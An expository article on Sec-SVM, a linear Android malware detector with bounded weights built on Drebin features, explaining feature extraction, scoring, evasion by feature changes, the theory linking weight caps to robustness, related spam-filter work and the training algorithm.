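# Bounded-weight linear classifiers for Android malware detection: training, tuning and testing Sec-SVM

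## How a Drebin-style detector scores an app

A bounded-weight linear classifier is a malware detector that gives each feature of an app a learned number, called a weight, adds up the weights of the features present, and flags the app if the total is high enough. Unlike other linear detectors, it limits the size of every weight. Without this limit, a few features can have such large weights that an attacker who changes only those features can make malware pass as benign.

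Demontis, Melis and colleagues introduced Sec-SVM, the best-known detector of this type for Android apps, in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). They built it on Drebin, which Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues presented in *DREBIN* (2014), and kept Drebin's features and scoring method. Researchers still use Drebin. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) uses it as the feature extractor in a new detection pipeline, and Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro chose it for *More Is Never Less* (2026), partly because more detectors share its features than those of any other Android extractor.

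### What the detector reads

An Android app reaches the phone as an APK file, which is a zip archive. A Drebin-style detector uses two of the files inside. The manifest, AndroidManifest.xml, declares the app's components and what it requests. The file classes.dex holds the compiled program as bytecode, which standard tools can convert into a readable listing.

The manifest names the app's components, which are of four types (Arp, 2019, *Efficient and Explainable Detection of Mobile Malware with Machine Learning*). Activities are screens, services run in the background, content providers share data with other apps, and broadcast receivers react to system events. Components communicate through messages called intents, and the manifest lists the intents an app listens for. Malicious apps often listen for the message that the phone has finished booting and then start a hidden service. The manifest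 also lists permissions, such as the right to send text messages. Android blocks API calls (calls to functions that the system provides) if the app lacks the matching permission.

Drebin reads both files without running the app, which makes it a static analysis. It writes down what it finds as text strings in eight sets:

| Set | Source | What the strings record |
|---|---|---|
| S1 Hardware components | Manifest | Hardware the app requests, such as camera or GPS |
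| S2 Requested permissions | Manifest | Every permission the app asks for |
| S3 App components | Manifest | Names of activities, services, providers and receivers |
| S4 Filtered intents | Manifest | System and app messages the app listens for |
| S5 Restricted API calls | Bytecode | Calls that need a permission |
| S6 Used permissions | Bytecode | Permissions that the calls in S5 actually use |
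| S7 Suspicious API calls | Bytecode | Calls common in malware, such as reading the device ID |
| S8 Network addresses | Bytecode | IP addresses, hostnames and URLs in the code |

(The extractor that Herzog and colleagues use sorts its strings into nine categories, but the principle is the same.)

Static analysis can miss malware that downloads its harmful code after installation, or stores it encrypted and decrypts it on the phone, because the strings that would reveal that code are not in the package. No choice of weights can make up for strings the extractor never found. Drebin does record the calls that load or decrypt code, so it can register that an app may be hiding something, but not what. Demontis and colleagues leave such malware out of their study. They argue that the traces of heavy concealment are themselves a reason to use dynamic analysis, which runs the app in a controlled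 environment. Dynamic analysis is slower, and Arp points out that malware can often recognise an emulated phone and avoid doing anything harmful there.

### From strings to a vector

Each distinct string in the training apps gets its own position in a long vector x. For a given app, position k is 1 if the app contains its string and 0 otherwise, regardless of how often or where the string occurs.

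The vector is very long. Arp and colleagues' version had about 545,000 positions. In *A Deep Dive Inside DREBIN* (2022), Daoudi, Allix and colleagues rebuilt the detector on apps from 2017, 2018 and 2019 and found between 1.2 and 1.5 million positions each time. *DeepTrust* (2025) gives 1,461,078 for the training data of a recent robustness competition. Any one app contains only a tiny fraction of the strings these positions represent, so a program can store only the positions set to 1.

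Many detectors keep only part of the vocabulary. Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 strings whose frequency differs most between malware and benign apps, which did not significantly affect Drebin's accuracy. *McNdroid* (2026) reduced its vocabulary from 501,525 strings to 2,390 by dropping those that hardly vary between apps.

A string outside the vocabulary has no weight and cannot affect the score. In the four-year Google Play collection that Herzog and colleagues use, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occur in the training year. Yet the share of an app's strings that their 10,000-string vocabulary contains barely falls, from a median of 28% in the training year to 27% in the test period. Most of the new strings were presumably never candidates for the vocabulary, because they are names or addresses that few apps share.

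### The score

A linear detector turns the vector into a single number:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = b + \sum_{k:\,x_k=1} w_k$$

Here w is the list of weights and b, the bias, is a constant that shifts every score equally. If f(x) is at least 0, the detector labels the app malware, and otherwise benign. Positive weights count towards malware and negative weights towards benign. (The original Drebin paper leaves out b and compares the sum with a threshold t, which comes to the same thing with b = −t.)

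Arp and colleagues list the five strongest features of FakeInstaller, a malware family that secretly sends expensive text messages, with weights averaged over the family: a suspicious call for sending SMS (1.12), the permission to send SMS (0.84), telephony hardware (0.57), a restricted call for sending text messages (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50). Together they add 3.55 to the score. An app with all five features would still score below zero if it also contained enough features with negative weights, because the detector adds all the weights together. Herzog and colleagues say this is why adding benign content to malware helps it evade detection.

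### How training sets the weights

Drebin learns its weights with a linear support vector machine (SVM). Given n training apps with labels y, where +1 means malware and −1 benign, the SVM looks for the w and b that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\,w \cdot w \;+\; C \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr)$$

The sum on the right is the hinge loss, which penalizes misclassified apps and correctly classified apps that score too close to the boundary. A malicious app that scores 1.4 has a loss of 0. One that scores 0.3 is classified correctly but has a loss of 0.7, and one that scores −0.5 is misclassified and has a loss of 1.5. For benign apps the signs flip, so the loss is 0 only if the score is −1 or lower.

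The term on the left is half the sum of the squared weights. Keeping it small widens the margin, the band between the two classes that training aims to keep empty. The margin runs from the line f(x) = −1 to the line f(x) = 1, and its width is 2 divided by the length of w. Keeping the term small also makes the detector less likely to fit quirks of the training apps. The constant C sets the balance between the two terms, and a high C allows larger weights in order to classify more training apps correctly. In preliminary runs, Demontis and colleagues found that C made little difference to accuracy until high values caused overfitting, and they settled on C = 1. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) uses the same value.

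Squaring the weights in the penalty already favors even weights to some extent. Suppose two features always occur together and need to contribute 2 between them. Putting all the weight on one gives a penalty of ½ × 2² = 2, while giving each a weight of 1 gives a penalty of only 1. But the objective sets no limit on any weight, so a feature that separates the training apps very well can still get a large one if that reduces the hinge loss by more than it increases the penalty. Sec-SVM keeps this objective and adds an upper and a lower bound on every weight.

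### Thresholds and measures

The default cut-off is zero. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but misses more malware, and lowering it does the reverse. Some systems use two cut-offs. *Don't Trust Us*, for example, uses the SVM's classification only when the score is clearly high or low, and sends the apps in between to dynamic analysis.

The detection rate, also known as recall or the true positive rate, is the share of malware that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign apps that it flags. Each can improve at the other's expense, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate, and papers on Sec-SVM usually report the detection rate at 1% false positives. On 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps, Arp and colleagues measured a detection rate of 94% for Drebin, against 10% to 50% for three earlier static methods, averaged over ten random splits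 into training and test apps. A random split lets a detector train on apps newer than some of the test apps, which tends to make its results look better.

Many papers report F1 instead. It combines recall with precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malware:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 depends heavily on how common malware is in the test data. With 94% detection, 1% false positives and the mix of apps in Drebin's own collection, precision is about 81% and F1 about 0.87. In an app store where 100 of 100,000 apps are malicious, the same detector catches 94 and raises 999 false alarms, so precision falls below 9% and F1 to about 0.16. F1 figures from datasets with different shares of malware are therefore not comparable. Whether a 1% false positive rate is tolerable depends on the use. Arp and colleagues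 thought it acceptable for a phone, given that the average US smartphone had 41 apps in 2012.

### Why Drebin is linear, and how few features it needs

Drebin's designers wanted a detector that could run on a phone. Training happens on a separate machine, and the phone only looks up and adds the weights of the features present in an app. The model that Arp and colleagues sent to the phone was about 280 kilobytes. Analyzing an app took 10 seconds on average on the five mobile devices they tried. On a desktop computer it took 750 milliseconds, which is fast enough to scan 100,000 apps in less than a day.

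The other attraction of scoring by a sum was that the detector could show which features raised an app's score. Drebin picks the features that raised it most and puts them into template sentences, such as one saying that the app requests permission to send SMS. These explanations can be incomplete and inconsistent. Daoudi and colleagues found that malicious apps in data like Drebin's had anywhere from 4 to more than 100 features with positive weights, so the top five may be nearly all the evidence against an app or only a small part of it. The top five also varied within a malware family, with 48 different features appearing in the top fives of 142 DroidKungFu samples.

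The same researchers asked how many features the detector needs. They ranked features by how much information each gives about the label, added them one at a time until F1 came within 0.01 of the full detector's, and then removed any that were unnecessary.

| Apps from | All features | F1 | Reduced set | F1 | F1 with the single top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,230,854 | 0.979 | 73 | 0.972 | 0.795 |
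| 2018 | 1,331,583 | 0.925 | 1,183 | 0.925 | 0.618 |
| 2017 | 1,486,191 | 0.928 | 241 | 0.918 | 0 |
| 2010–2012 | 389,957 | 0.944 | 296 | 0.934 | 0 |

The 2019 result is the most striking but probably the least typical. One family made up 78.6% of that year's malware, and much of the result depended on a single call that appeared in 97.7% of benign apps but only 17.3% of malware. Still, a few hundred features were nearly enough in two of the other three datasets, and 1,183 were nearly enough in the third.

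Arp found that a standard SVM gave a non-zero weight to roughly 6% of the available features, which came to 205,038 in 2015. A variant that penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares kept about 0.3% and detected about as much malware. Most of the vocabulary is therefore redundant, which makes the model easier to store but also means that a detector can score very well in ordinary tests while relying on a small number of strings.

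### Evasion: adding and removing features

Evasion means changing a malicious app so that a trained detector labels it benign. The usual worst case is perfect knowledge, in which the attacker knows the features, the training data and the learned weights. Demontis and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, but test against it because it shows the most damage an attacker could do with a given number of changes. This damage is simple to calculate for a linear detector, since adding or removing a feature changes the score by exactly that feature's weight. However, the calculation only changes the feature vector, and there may be no working app that matches the new vector.

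Evaluations report either the detection rate after the attack or the attack success rate, which is the share of malware detected before modification that the detector labels benign afterwards. If a detector catches 940 of 1,000 malicious apps, then labels 470 of those benign once they are modified, the attack success rate is 50% and the detection rate falls from 94% to 47%. The 60 apps that the detector missed from the start lower the detection rate but are left out of the attack success rate.

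An attacker can lower a score by adding features with negative weights or by removing features with positive ones. Adding is usually easier, because an extra permission does not disturb anything the app already does, and code that never runs can add more features. An extractor that skipped unreachable code would force the attacker to alter code that does run and risk breaking the app.

Removing features can break the malware's functions. For example, an app that earns money by sending text messages needs the permission to send them. Concealing an API call can introduce other calls that look just as suspicious, and a small mistake can make Android shut the app down. Demontis and colleagues therefore let their strongest simulated attacker add any feature but remove features only from the bytecode, not the manifest. Herzog and colleagues test only additions, though they acknowledge that removal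 is feasible.

Daoudi and colleagues found that at least 88.9% of the features in each dataset they examined were component names or network addresses, which developers can change without affecting what the app does. They renamed one activity in one malicious app, and Drebin no longer detected it. Demontis and colleagues had argued that renaming components is hard to automate, because the names in the manifest and the bytecode have to keep matching. That may be true across thousands of apps, but the difficulty of automation offers little protection if changing a single name is enough to evade detection. A large positive weight is much more reliable on a permission that the malware needs than on the name of one of its activities.

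## Why capping each weight forces an attacker to change more features

Daoudi and colleagues renamed one activity in an app, and Drebin no longer detected the app. The old name's weight must have been larger than the app's whole score. Capping every weight prevents a single change like this from hiding any app that scores at least as much as the cap. The number of changes an attacker then needs can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

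### The minimum number of changes

Suppose every weight lies between −B and B. Since adding or removing a feature changes the score by exactly that feature's weight, no single change can lower the score by more than B. After k changes, the score is still at least f(x) − kB. The detector labels an app benign only if the score is below zero, so evasion requires kB > f(x). The smallest whole number k for which this can hold is

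$$k_{\min} = \left\lfloor \frac{f(x)}{B} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. An app that scores 2.0 under a cap of 0.5 needs at least five changes, because four can only bring it to exactly zero, which still counts as malware. If the operator has raised the cut-off from zero to t, then f(x) − t takes the place of f(x). With a cut-off of 0.5, the same app needs only four changes, so an operator who raises the cut-off to reduce false alarms also gives up some protection.

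The minimum holds whatever the attacker knows. Perfect knowledge helps the attacker get close to it, while an attacker who has to guess the weights will waste some changes. Even with perfect knowledge, the true number can be higher, because the attacker may run out of changes that lower the score by the full B. To find the exact number for a linear detector, one sorts the allowed changes by how much each lowers the score, then adds them up from the largest until the total exceeds f(x). An attacker who only adds features can lower the score only with features that have negative weights, so the cap on positive weights does not directly limit how much a single change can lower it.

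The formula counts changes to the feature vector. One edit to a real app can switch several features at once, so an attacker may need fewer edits than the number the formula gives.

Counting also treats all changes as equally hard. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), use a more general cost for the attacker:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

Here x^a is the instance the attacker starts from, and a_i is the effort needed to change feature i by one unit. The argument for the minimum still applies. If no weight is larger than c times the effort of changing its feature by one unit, the attacker's total effort must exceed f(x)/c. A permission that takes ten times as much effort to remove as an activity name could therefore carry ten times the weight without making evasion easier. Using the same cap for every feature in effect assumes that all changes take the same effort.

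### An example with and without retraining

Suppose a malicious app has six features, three with weights of 1.6, 0.6 and 0.3 and three with a weight of 0. With a bias of −0.5, its score is 2.0. Five other features in the vocabulary are absent from the app, one with a weight of −2.5 and four with a weight of −0.5 each. Adding the feature at −2.5 lowers the score to −0.5, so an attacker can evade the detector with a single addition.

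Clipping the weights at 0.5 without retraining changes any weight above 0.5 to 0.5 and any weight below −0.5 to −0.5. The app's three weighted features now contribute 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and its score drops to 0.8. The attacker can evade detection by adding two features. That is only one more than before, even though the largest weight is a fifth of what it was, because clipping also removed more than half of the score.

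Retraining with the cap in place can restore the score by giving weight to features that previously had none. If the app's three other features each get a weight of 0.4, the score returns to 2.0, and the attacker has to add five features.

| | Original | Clipped at 0.5 | Retrained with a cap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of features in the app | 1.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
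| Weights of absent features | −2.5 and four of −0.5 | five of −0.5 | five of −0.5 |
| Score | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Score divided by largest absolute weight | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Fewest additions needed | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The minimum number of changes an attacker needs depends on the ratio of the app's score to the cap. Dividing all the weights, the bias and the cap by ten would lower the cap to 0.05, but every app would keep its label and the attacker would still need five additions. The hinge loss discourages this shrinking because it penalises malware that scores below 1. A malicious training app with no hinge loss scores at least 1, so with a cap of B the attacker needs at least ⌊1/B⌋ + 1 changes, which is three for a cap of 0.5 and eleven for a cap of 0.1.

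Fewer apps can reach a score of 1 under a tighter cap. An app with p positively weighted features can score at most b + pB, where b is the bias and B is the cap. With a bias of −0.5 and a cap of 0.1, it would need at least 15 such features to reach 1. Unless the bias is positive, the formula can never guarantee more than p + 1 changes, however tight the cap. If an app has only four such features, as some did in Daoudi and colleagues' count, and retraining gives no others in it a positive weight, then no cap can guarantee more than five changes.

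The cap is useful only if the features are redundant, meaning that several of them carry overlapping evidence. *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) calls redundancy "a necessary prerequisite" for its bounded-weight method. In the FakeInstaller family, the five strongest features would add at most 2.5 to the score instead of 3.55 if their weights were clipped at 0.5, and training would have to make up the missing 1.05 with other features of those apps. Several of the five also come from the same behaviour, sending text messages. If one edit can hide an API call that is listed as both suspicious and restricted, those two features are redundant for detection but offer little extra protection.

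### Measuring sensitivity to changes

Demontis and colleagues arrive at the cap by asking how far the score can fall per changed feature. For an app x and its modified version x′, they define the detector's sensitivity as

$$\Delta f(x,x') = \frac{f(x)-f(x')}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_1} = \frac{w\cdot(x-x')}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_1}$$

The denominator is the ℓ1 norm of the difference, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all features. For vectors of zeros and ones, this is the number of changed features, K. The bias cancels out in the numerator.

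Sort the weights by absolute size, so that |w₍₁₎| is the largest. K changes can lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights, and so

$$\Delta f(x,x') \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}| \;\le\; \max_j |w_j| = \lVert w\rVert_\infty$$

The second step holds because the average of a set of numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. The last expression is the largest absolute value among the weights, called their ℓ∞ norm. Reducing this norm therefore limits the average effect of a change, however many changes the attacker makes. For the original detector in the example, the middle expression is 2.5 for one change and 2.05 for two. After retraining, it is 0.5 for any number of changes up to seven.

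To compare detectors on the same scale, Demontis and colleagues assume that the absolute weights sum to 1. Dividing f by the sum of its absolute weights achieves this for any linear detector without changing its labels. With d features, the largest absolute weight is then between 1/d, when all the absolute weights are equal, and 1, when only one feature has a nonzero weight. For a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, that range is 0.0001 to 1. A detector with equal absolute weights therefore has the lowest worst-case sensitivity to feature changes.

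Sensitivity does not take the score into account, however. A detector with weights of equal size and random signs would have the lowest possible sensitivity but would be useless. Low sensitivity protects detection only when the malware scores well above the cut-off before the attacker changes it, so Sec-SVM still needs the hinge loss. The ratio f(x)/B accounts for both score and sensitivity, and it stays the same when the weights are rescaled.

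### Why sparse changes call for a limit on the largest weight

Another argument for the cap comes from the theory of training. Most textbooks present the regulariser, the part of the training objective that penalises large weights, as a guard against overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that it also guards against changes to the data, and that the choice of regulariser determines which changes.

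They imagine that someone shifts each training example x_i by some amount δ_i, with a limited total budget c for all the examples together. The detector has to minimise the hinge loss under the worst shifts that this budget allows. They show that this problem has the same solutions as ordinary training with a penalty:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert_* \le c}\;\sum_{i}\max\bigl(0,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\bigr) \;=\; \min_{w,b}\; c\lVert w\rVert+\sum_i\max\bigl(0,1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr)$$

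The starred norm on the left measures the shifts, and the norm on the right measures the weights. The two norms are dual, which means that c‖w‖ is the most that a shift of size c can change the score.

| What the budget c limits | Worst way to spend it | Largest change in score | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1) | All on the feature with the largest absolute weight | c × largest absolute weight | ℓ∞ norm |
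| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | Across all features, in proportion to their weights | c × length of w | ℓ2 norm, as in the standard SVM |
| Largest change to any one feature (ℓ∞) | c on every feature | c × sum of absolute weights | ℓ1 norm |

With two weights of 3 and 4 and a budget of 1, the largest changes in score are 4, 5 and 7 respectively.

The proof uses the fact that shifting an example by some amount can raise its hinge loss by at most that amount times ‖w‖. Dividing the budget c among many examples therefore cannot raise the total loss by more than c‖w‖. To show that the worst case reaches this bound, Xu and colleagues assume that the training data are not separable, meaning that no linear detector classifies every example correctly. At least one example is then on the wrong side of the boundary. Its hinge loss is already positive and rises one for one as its score gets worse, so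 spending the whole budget on it adds exactly c‖w‖. If the data are separable, the penalised objective may overstate the worst case but cannot understate it.

For Drebin features, the sum of the changes is the natural measure, because each string is either present or absent and an attacker can add or remove only a limited number of them. This is a sparse attack, and the matching penalty is on the largest weight. The squared penalty of a standard SVM suits a dense attack, in which small changes are spread over many features. Dense attacks make more sense for images, where an attacker can alter every pixel slightly without anyone noticing. The theorem uses the length of w and the SVM uses half its square, but for a suitable choice of C the two give the same detector.

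In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), Demontis, Russu and colleagues tested this pairing with five SVMs that differed only in their penalty. In the spam test, the simulated attacker could add or remove any of 200 words. In the PDF malware test, the features were counts of 114 keywords, and the attacker could only increase them, because removing keywords can break the file. In both tests, detection declined most slowly for the SVM with a penalty on the largest weight as the attacker made more changes. On images of handwritten digits, this SVM was also more secure than the standard SVM against sparse attacks, but less secure against dense ones.

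These results fit the theory well, but the experiments were small. Each run used 250 legitimate and 250 malicious samples for training and as many for testing, with far fewer features than any Drebin-style detector. The tuning procedure also favoured even weights. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* also argues for matching the regulariser to the attack, again using spam and PDF malware, and adds that penalising the two kinds of classification error unequally can improve security further. A higher training penalty for missed malware should help by raising malware scores relative to the cap, though it would probably also cause more false alarms.

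The theorem describes an evasion attack only approximately. It sets one limit on the total change across the training set and allows changes to benign examples, whereas a real attacker can modify every malicious app and has no reason to touch the benign ones. Xu and colleagues deliberately avoided giving each of m examples its own limit, because the total change could then reach mc and the resulting detector would be too conservative for ordinary noise. Also, when features are either 0 or 1, an attacker with ten changes cannot apply all ten to the feature with the largest weight. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to penalise the largest weight, but working out how many changes a particular app can withstand requires the minimum derived above.

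Sec-SVM keeps the squared penalty and adds bounds on the weights, known as a box constraint, instead of using the ℓ∞ penalty. With the same cap on all features, this makes little theoretical difference, because Xu and colleagues' theorem allows any additional penalty in the objective, and capping the largest weight has the same effect as a penalty on it of suitable strength. Demontis and colleagues chose bounds so that they could set them separately for features that are easier or harder to manipulate.

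### Security against sparsity

A sparse detector has most of its weights at exactly zero. The ℓ1 penalty produces such detectors because it increases by the same amount for each unit of weight, whichever feature receives it, so training tends to put the weight on the most informative features and give the rest none. A penalty on the largest weight instead spreads weight across more features, because once one feature has reached the maximum, raising the others to the same level doesn't increase the penalty. As the bounds of Sec-SVM become tighter, more weights end up exactly at the upper or lower bound.

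Security against sparse attacks therefore conflicts with sparse weights. Demontis and colleagues call this an implicit trade-off, because a sparse model is efficient but an attacker may evade it by changing only a few features. A secure model relies on many features, some of them redundant, and has to store a weight for each.

An Android detector needs little storage for its weights. At four bytes each, 10,000 weights take up 40 kilobytes, and the 1.5 million features of a full recent vocabulary would need about 6 megabytes. Scoring an app is hardly slower either, since the detector adds up only the weights of the features the app contains. The loss of clear explanations may matter more. If thirty features in an app all have the maximum weight, there is no basis for choosing which five to name in Drebin's explanation.

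Where sparsity does matter, a designer can mix the two penalties. Demontis, Russu and colleagues propose an "octagonal" regulariser:

$$(1-\rho)\lVert w\rVert_1+\rho\lVert w\rVert_\infty, \qquad 0<\rho<1$$

A higher ρ favours security and a lower one favours sparsity. In their spam and PDF tests, this gave much sparser weights than the pure ℓ∞ penalty and still reasonable security. They also define a measure of how even the weights are:

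$$E=\frac{\lVert w\rVert_1}{d\,\lVert w\rVert_\infty}$$

E is 1 if all weights have the same absolute value and 1/d if only one is nonzero. For the three detectors in the example above, with 11 features each, E is 0.25, 0.69 and 0.91.

In that example, E rises with the number of changes needed, but this is not always so. On the PDF data, the octagonal SVM had less even weights than the standard SVM but was more secure. The simulated attacker could only add keywords, whereas E counts all weights equally, including those that matter only to an attacker who removes keywords. E is convenient for tuning, but a designer who wants to know how secure a detector is should simulate the attack.

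Sparsity can help defend against some attacks. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses sparsity in the data, rather than in the weights, to protect a linear classifier of handwritten digits against small changes to every pixel. Advice from image recognition may not carry over to malware detection, because typical attacks on images make small changes to many pixels, which is almost the reverse of the attacks a Drebin-style detector faces.

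### Earlier versions in spam filtering

Researchers worked out most of these ideas on spam filters, which have much the same structure. A simple filter records which words an email contains and adds up their weights. Spammers respond by misspelling words that suggest spam or adding harmless ones.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a classifier against the deletion of features. For each training example, their method, FDROP, assumes that an adversary deletes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer, and it then minimises the hinge loss on what remains:

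$$\min_w\;\frac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+s_i\bigr)$$

Here s_i is the sum of those K largest contributions. A classifier that depends on one strong feature does badly under this objective, because the adversary always deletes that feature. In a synthetic test with 20 features, Globerson and Roweis deleted the most informative feature from the test data with increasing probability. A standard SVM's error rose, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant.

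The optimisation solves the worst case exactly for a given K, but the designer still has to choose K. The method treats all features as equally easy to delete and ignores additions, which are easier to make than deletions in an Android app. The greatest obstacle is size, because the number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of features. Globerson and Roweis considered the method feasible for about a thousand of each. Drebin's collection of 129,013 apps, with a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, would need on the order of a billion variables.

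Globerson and Roweis also objected to simpler methods, arguing that a regulariser that merely spreads the weight is generic and cannot adapt to the classification task. The same objection applies to a uniform cap, which limits the weight of a permission the malware needs just as strictly as the weight of a name its developer can change at will. However, training with a cap takes far less computation.

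*Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008), the shorter first version of their 2009 article with Xiao, came closest to Sec-SVM. Its adversary also deletes features, but each feature has an importance value, and the total value of the deleted features must stay below a limit. Dekel and Shamir also confine the weights to what they call a hyper-box, so that no weight exceeds a constant C in absolute value. (This C is a weight bound, unlike the C in the SVM objective.) Their reasons were that sparsity makes a classifier more vulnerable to an adversary and that the ℓ∞ norm fitted most naturally into their proof of how well the classifier would do on new data.

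If one feature happened to match the label perfectly, training a standard SVM would put most of the weight on that feature. Dekel and colleagues use this extreme case to illustrate the weakness of the SVM's squared penalty.

Their formulation also required a lot of computation. Listing every set of deletions would give about 50 million constraints per example for two deletions among 10,000 features. They found a much smaller equivalent when every feature is 0 or 1, and a close approximation for other values. The running time still grew with the square of the number of features. A second, faster algorithm seemed to be slightly less accurate. The designer had to choose the importance values by judgement.

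In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) argued less formally that a spam filter should avoid giving the most informative words too much weight and the less informative ones too little, because a spammer can often guess which words count most. One of their techniques trains several classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and averages the weights. If a strong feature is in only half of the subsets, it has no weight in the other half of the classifiers, which have to rely on weaker features instead. The averaged weights are therefore usually more even than those of a single classifier trained on all the features.

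Bagging, a related technique, gives each classifier a random resample of the training emails instead of a subset of the features. Neither kind of averaging worked reliably. In simulated worst-case attacks on text classifiers, bagging made the weights more even and evasion harder, but random feature subsets never made an SVM harder to evade, even when they evened out its weights slightly. On the tests used by SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, only the feature subsets helped. SpamAssassin's developers had been adjusting the learned weights by hand. Their weights were more even than those from any of the learning methods and harder to evade than those of a single trained classifier, but less accurate when there was no attack.

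Demontis and colleagues fairly call such earlier methods heuristic. Averaging makes even weights likely, but nothing in training limits the largest one, so the designer learns only afterwards how much a single feature change can affect the score. Demontis and colleagues also claim that nobody in adversarial machine learning had pointed out the link between the ℓ∞ norm and security. That is harder to accept, because Dekel and Shamir had bounded each weight nine years earlier to resist an adversary. Sec-SVM's contribution was to derive the cap from the detector's sensitivity to both added and removed features, and to build it into an SVM that is still efficient enough to train on a large collection of apps.

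## Training a linear SVM with bounded weights

To train Sec-SVM, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the SVM objective. After each adjustment, it moves any weight past a bound back to it. This adds only a few lines to an ordinary training program. However, the result depends on details such as step sizes, and the available implementations differ from the published algorithm and from each other.

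### Cutting the vocabulary to 10,000 strings

Demontis and colleagues found more than a million distinct strings in their apps and kept the 10,000 with the highest values of

$$\bigl|\,p(x_k=1\mid y=+1)-p(x_k=1\mid y=-1)\,\bigr|$$

This is the difference between the share of malicious training apps that contain string k and the share of benign ones that do. A string in 40% of malware and 5% of benign apps scores 0.35, while one in 1% of malware and no benign apps scores only 0.01, even though every training app that contains it is malicious. Common strings therefore tend to rank higher. The ranking also doesn't account for how easily an attacker could change a string. Of the 10,000 strings that Demontis and colleagues kept, 3,777 were network addresses.

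An ordinary SVM can be trained without first reducing the number of features. *Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial for SecML, a Python library that tests the security of machine learning, trains one on about half of 12,550 apps with all 1,227,080 features. This works because SecML can use a sparse format, which leaves out the zeros. A full table of the 12,550 apps would take up about 62 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, compared with half a gigabyte for 10,000 features. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) reduced the number of features because their software, PyTorch, did not support sparse vectors.

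They ranked the strings differently, using a linear model with a squared penalty on its weights. The 10,000 strings they kept gave almost the same AUROC, a measure of how well the scores rank malware above benign apps. Herzog and colleagues use a similar method from Kan and colleagues that keeps the strings with the largest absolute weights in a linear SVM.

Ranking strings by a model's weights takes account of how they occur together, while ranking by frequency considers each string alone, but this may not make the weights a better guide for Sec-SVM. If several strings carry the same evidence, they have similar frequencies, so the frequency ranking keeps or drops them together. An ordinary SVM may divide the weight among them, so each ranks lower than it would alone. Sec-SVM needs these redundant strings to make up for the weight that the cap removes. This argument is based only on how the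 rankings work, and testing it would require training Sec-SVM on both vocabularies.

Whatever the method, the ranking must use only training apps. Herzog and colleagues add that the selection has to come before the test period. Suppose a new malware family accounts for 5 training apps and 300 test apps, all of which contact the same address. A ranking based on the training apps alone would place that address too low to enter the vocabulary. If the ranking also used the test apps, the address would be included, and training could give it a positive weight because of the 5 training apps. The detector would then catch more of the 300 test apps, but only because their labels had influenced its vocabulary. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing, carries the same risk unless the program repeats the selection each time without the held-back apps.

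### The problem to solve

Sec-SVM minimises the ordinary SVM objective, subject to a lower and an upper bound on each weight:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac12\,w\cdot w+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_k^{\text{lb}}\le w_k\le w_k^{\text{ub}}\ \text{ for every } k$$

The bounds can differ between features, but most implementations use the same pair for all of them. The bias b has no bounds.

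The problem is convex, so it has no local minima where training could get stuck above the true minimum. Both parts of the SVM objective are convex, and the bounds preserve convexity because the average of two sets of weights within the bounds is also within them. The squared penalty ensures that only one set of weights is optimal, although several values of the bias may sometimes be equally good. Two correct programs that run for long enough should therefore reach the same weights, wherever they start.

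Demontis and colleagues note that the same bounds work with other convex losses and penalties, so a designer could also bound the weights of other classifiers, such as logistic regression.

### The algorithm step by step

Demontis and colleagues use a form of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates from a random sample of apps how to change the weights. The program starts with random weights inside the bounds and a random bias, computes the objective, and then repeats these steps:

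1. Draw a sample S of training apps.
2. Compute the subgradient, which gives the rate at which the objective changes with each weight and with the bias.
3. Choose a step size η.
4. Subtract η times the subgradient from the weights.
5. Project the weights onto the box, by setting any weight above its upper bound or below its lower bound to that bound.
6. Subtract η times the bias's subgradient from the bias.
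7. Recompute the objective, and stop if it has changed by less than a small constant ε.

The subgradients in step 2 are

$$\nabla_w = w + C\sum_{i\in S} g_i\,x_i,\qquad \nabla_b = C\sum_{i\in S} g_i$$

where g_i is −y_i if the app has a positive hinge loss, and 0 otherwise. Apps that already score well beyond the boundary on the correct side have no influence on the update. (The term "subgradient" is needed because the hinge loss has a corner at y f(x) = 1, where it has no single slope.)

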